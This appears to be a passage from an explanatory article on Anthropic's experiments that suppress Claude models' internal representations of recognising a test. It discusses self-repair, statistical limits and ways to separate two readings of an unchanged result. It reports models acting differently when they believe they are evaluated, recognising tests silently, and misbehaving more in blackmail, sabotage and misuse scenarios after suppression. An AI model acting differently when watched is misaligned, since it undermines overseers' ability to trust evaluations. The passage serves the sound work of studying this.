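| Opus 4.6 | 4 from prompt pairs | Pairs of unrelated sentences | Moderate rise in audits from one vector; much smaller effects from the others and from controls |
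| Mythos Preview, early version | 3 from prompt pairs | Pairs of unrelated sentences | Moderate rise in audits, mainly in helping with misuse |

In Opus 4.5, the random features used as controls also raised misbehaviour, so Anthropic concluded that part of the effect came from pushing the model into an unusual state. Self-repair researchers worry that ablation does the same. The effects on deception were limited in Mythos Preview, but the same three vectors raised deception more in Claude Opus 4.7 than in earlier models.

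By the summer of 2026, this kind of work was a regular part of Anthropic's safety reports. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 and its card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 both list analyses of model internals under the reliability of the alignment assessment. Behaviour can still count for more, as it did that August when Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing a series of recent incidents in cybersecurity tests.

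### Two readings of an unchanged result

Suppression often did not change how much the models misbehaved. Sonnet 4.5 still never misbehaved in scenarios about financial crime. Opus 4.6's rate of misbehaviour stayed close to zero in tests of sabotage, blackmail and framing someone for a crime, although the model mentioned testing much less often. Anthropic took the Sonnet results as a positive sign that the model's good behaviour did not depend entirely on recognising tests.

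The other possible reading is that recognising the test did matter, but the model still recognised it. The vector might capture the tendency to mention a test more than the recognition itself, or the intervention might be too weak. Other parts of the network might also supply the same information once the usual signal is gone, as backup heads do with names. The text of the scenario is still available to every layer, so a later layer could detect again that the scenario is contrived. Suppressing the vector at every layer makes this harder but doesn't prevent it, because the information could be represented in another direction.

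Anthropic's measurements show that the second reading is a serious possibility. On the blackmail test, its researchers used an activation oracle to look for signs that Opus 4.6 recognised the test without mentioning it. Suppression almost eliminated the model's remarks about being tested. It also greatly reduced silent recognition, but that remained fairly common. The model's good behaviour in that test therefore can't show how it would act if it believed the situation was real.

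How much recognition remained is uncertain. The researchers checked 50 tokens in each response and counted the response as showing recognition if the oracle's description of any one of them suggested a test. If the oracle were wrong on 2 percent of tokens, and its errors were independent, it would wrongly flag 64 percent of responses. The remaining recognition also doesn't prove that the network repaired itself, because the push might have left some of the original signal behind. To show repair, researchers would have to find a representation that did more after the suppression than before it.

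The most direct way to separate the two readings is to measure recognition in each run with a tool that does not depend on the suppressed vector, and then look only at the runs where recognition has disappeared. If the model still behaves well in those runs, its behaviour probably did not depend on recognition. Varying the strength of the suppression would also help. If recognition falls steadily while behaviour stays the same, the first reading becomes more likely. The range of strengths that can be tested is limited because stronger suppression makes the model incoherent.

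Anthropic's comparisons mostly suppress one vector at a time, just as early circuit studies ablated one head at a time. To test for self-repair directly, researchers could search for backups by suppressing the most effective vector and then checking whether suppressing any of the others has a larger effect than it did before. This is conditional co-ablation applied to directions instead of heads. If suppressing two vectors together caused misbehaviour that suppressing either alone did not, the unchanged results for single vectors would have been misleading.

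Sample size also matters. With some vectors, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in 0 of 100 scenarios, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3 percent. To rule out a rate of 1 in 1,000, a developer would need around 3,000 scenarios without misbehaviour.

Researchers can also check the method on a model whose behaviour they already know. *Tim Hua's Shortform* describes training models to act differently when they are being evaluated. If suppressing such a model's recognition of the test makes it act as it does elsewhere, then an unchanged result in another model is stronger evidence that recognising the test did not affect its behaviour. But success on these models may not carry over to natural behaviour, since Karvonen and colleagues found that tools which work well on deliberately trained behaviour did not help there.

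A changed result can also be interpreted in two ways. When Opus 4.6 helped more with harmful requests after suppression, Anthropic noted that it might do the same in real use. But checking whether a request is a test might also be part of how the model detects misuse, in which case it would run the same check on real requests and refuse the harmful ones. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Claude Opus 4.6* that this should not be very hard to test. One way would be to measure whether the representation is active on harmful requests from real use, and whether suppressing it there makes the model more likely to help.

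The alternative is to create situations that the model can't tell from real ones, which requires no intervention and so can't trigger self-repair. According to *Claude Opus 4.8 The System Card*, a review of a later safety report, Anthropic did this for Opus 4.8 with internal pilot use and test environments that it believed the model could not distinguish from real use, and the results looked good. But whether a model can tell the difference needs checking for each new model. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations appear to largely distinguish tests from real use, with only modest effects on behaviour so far.
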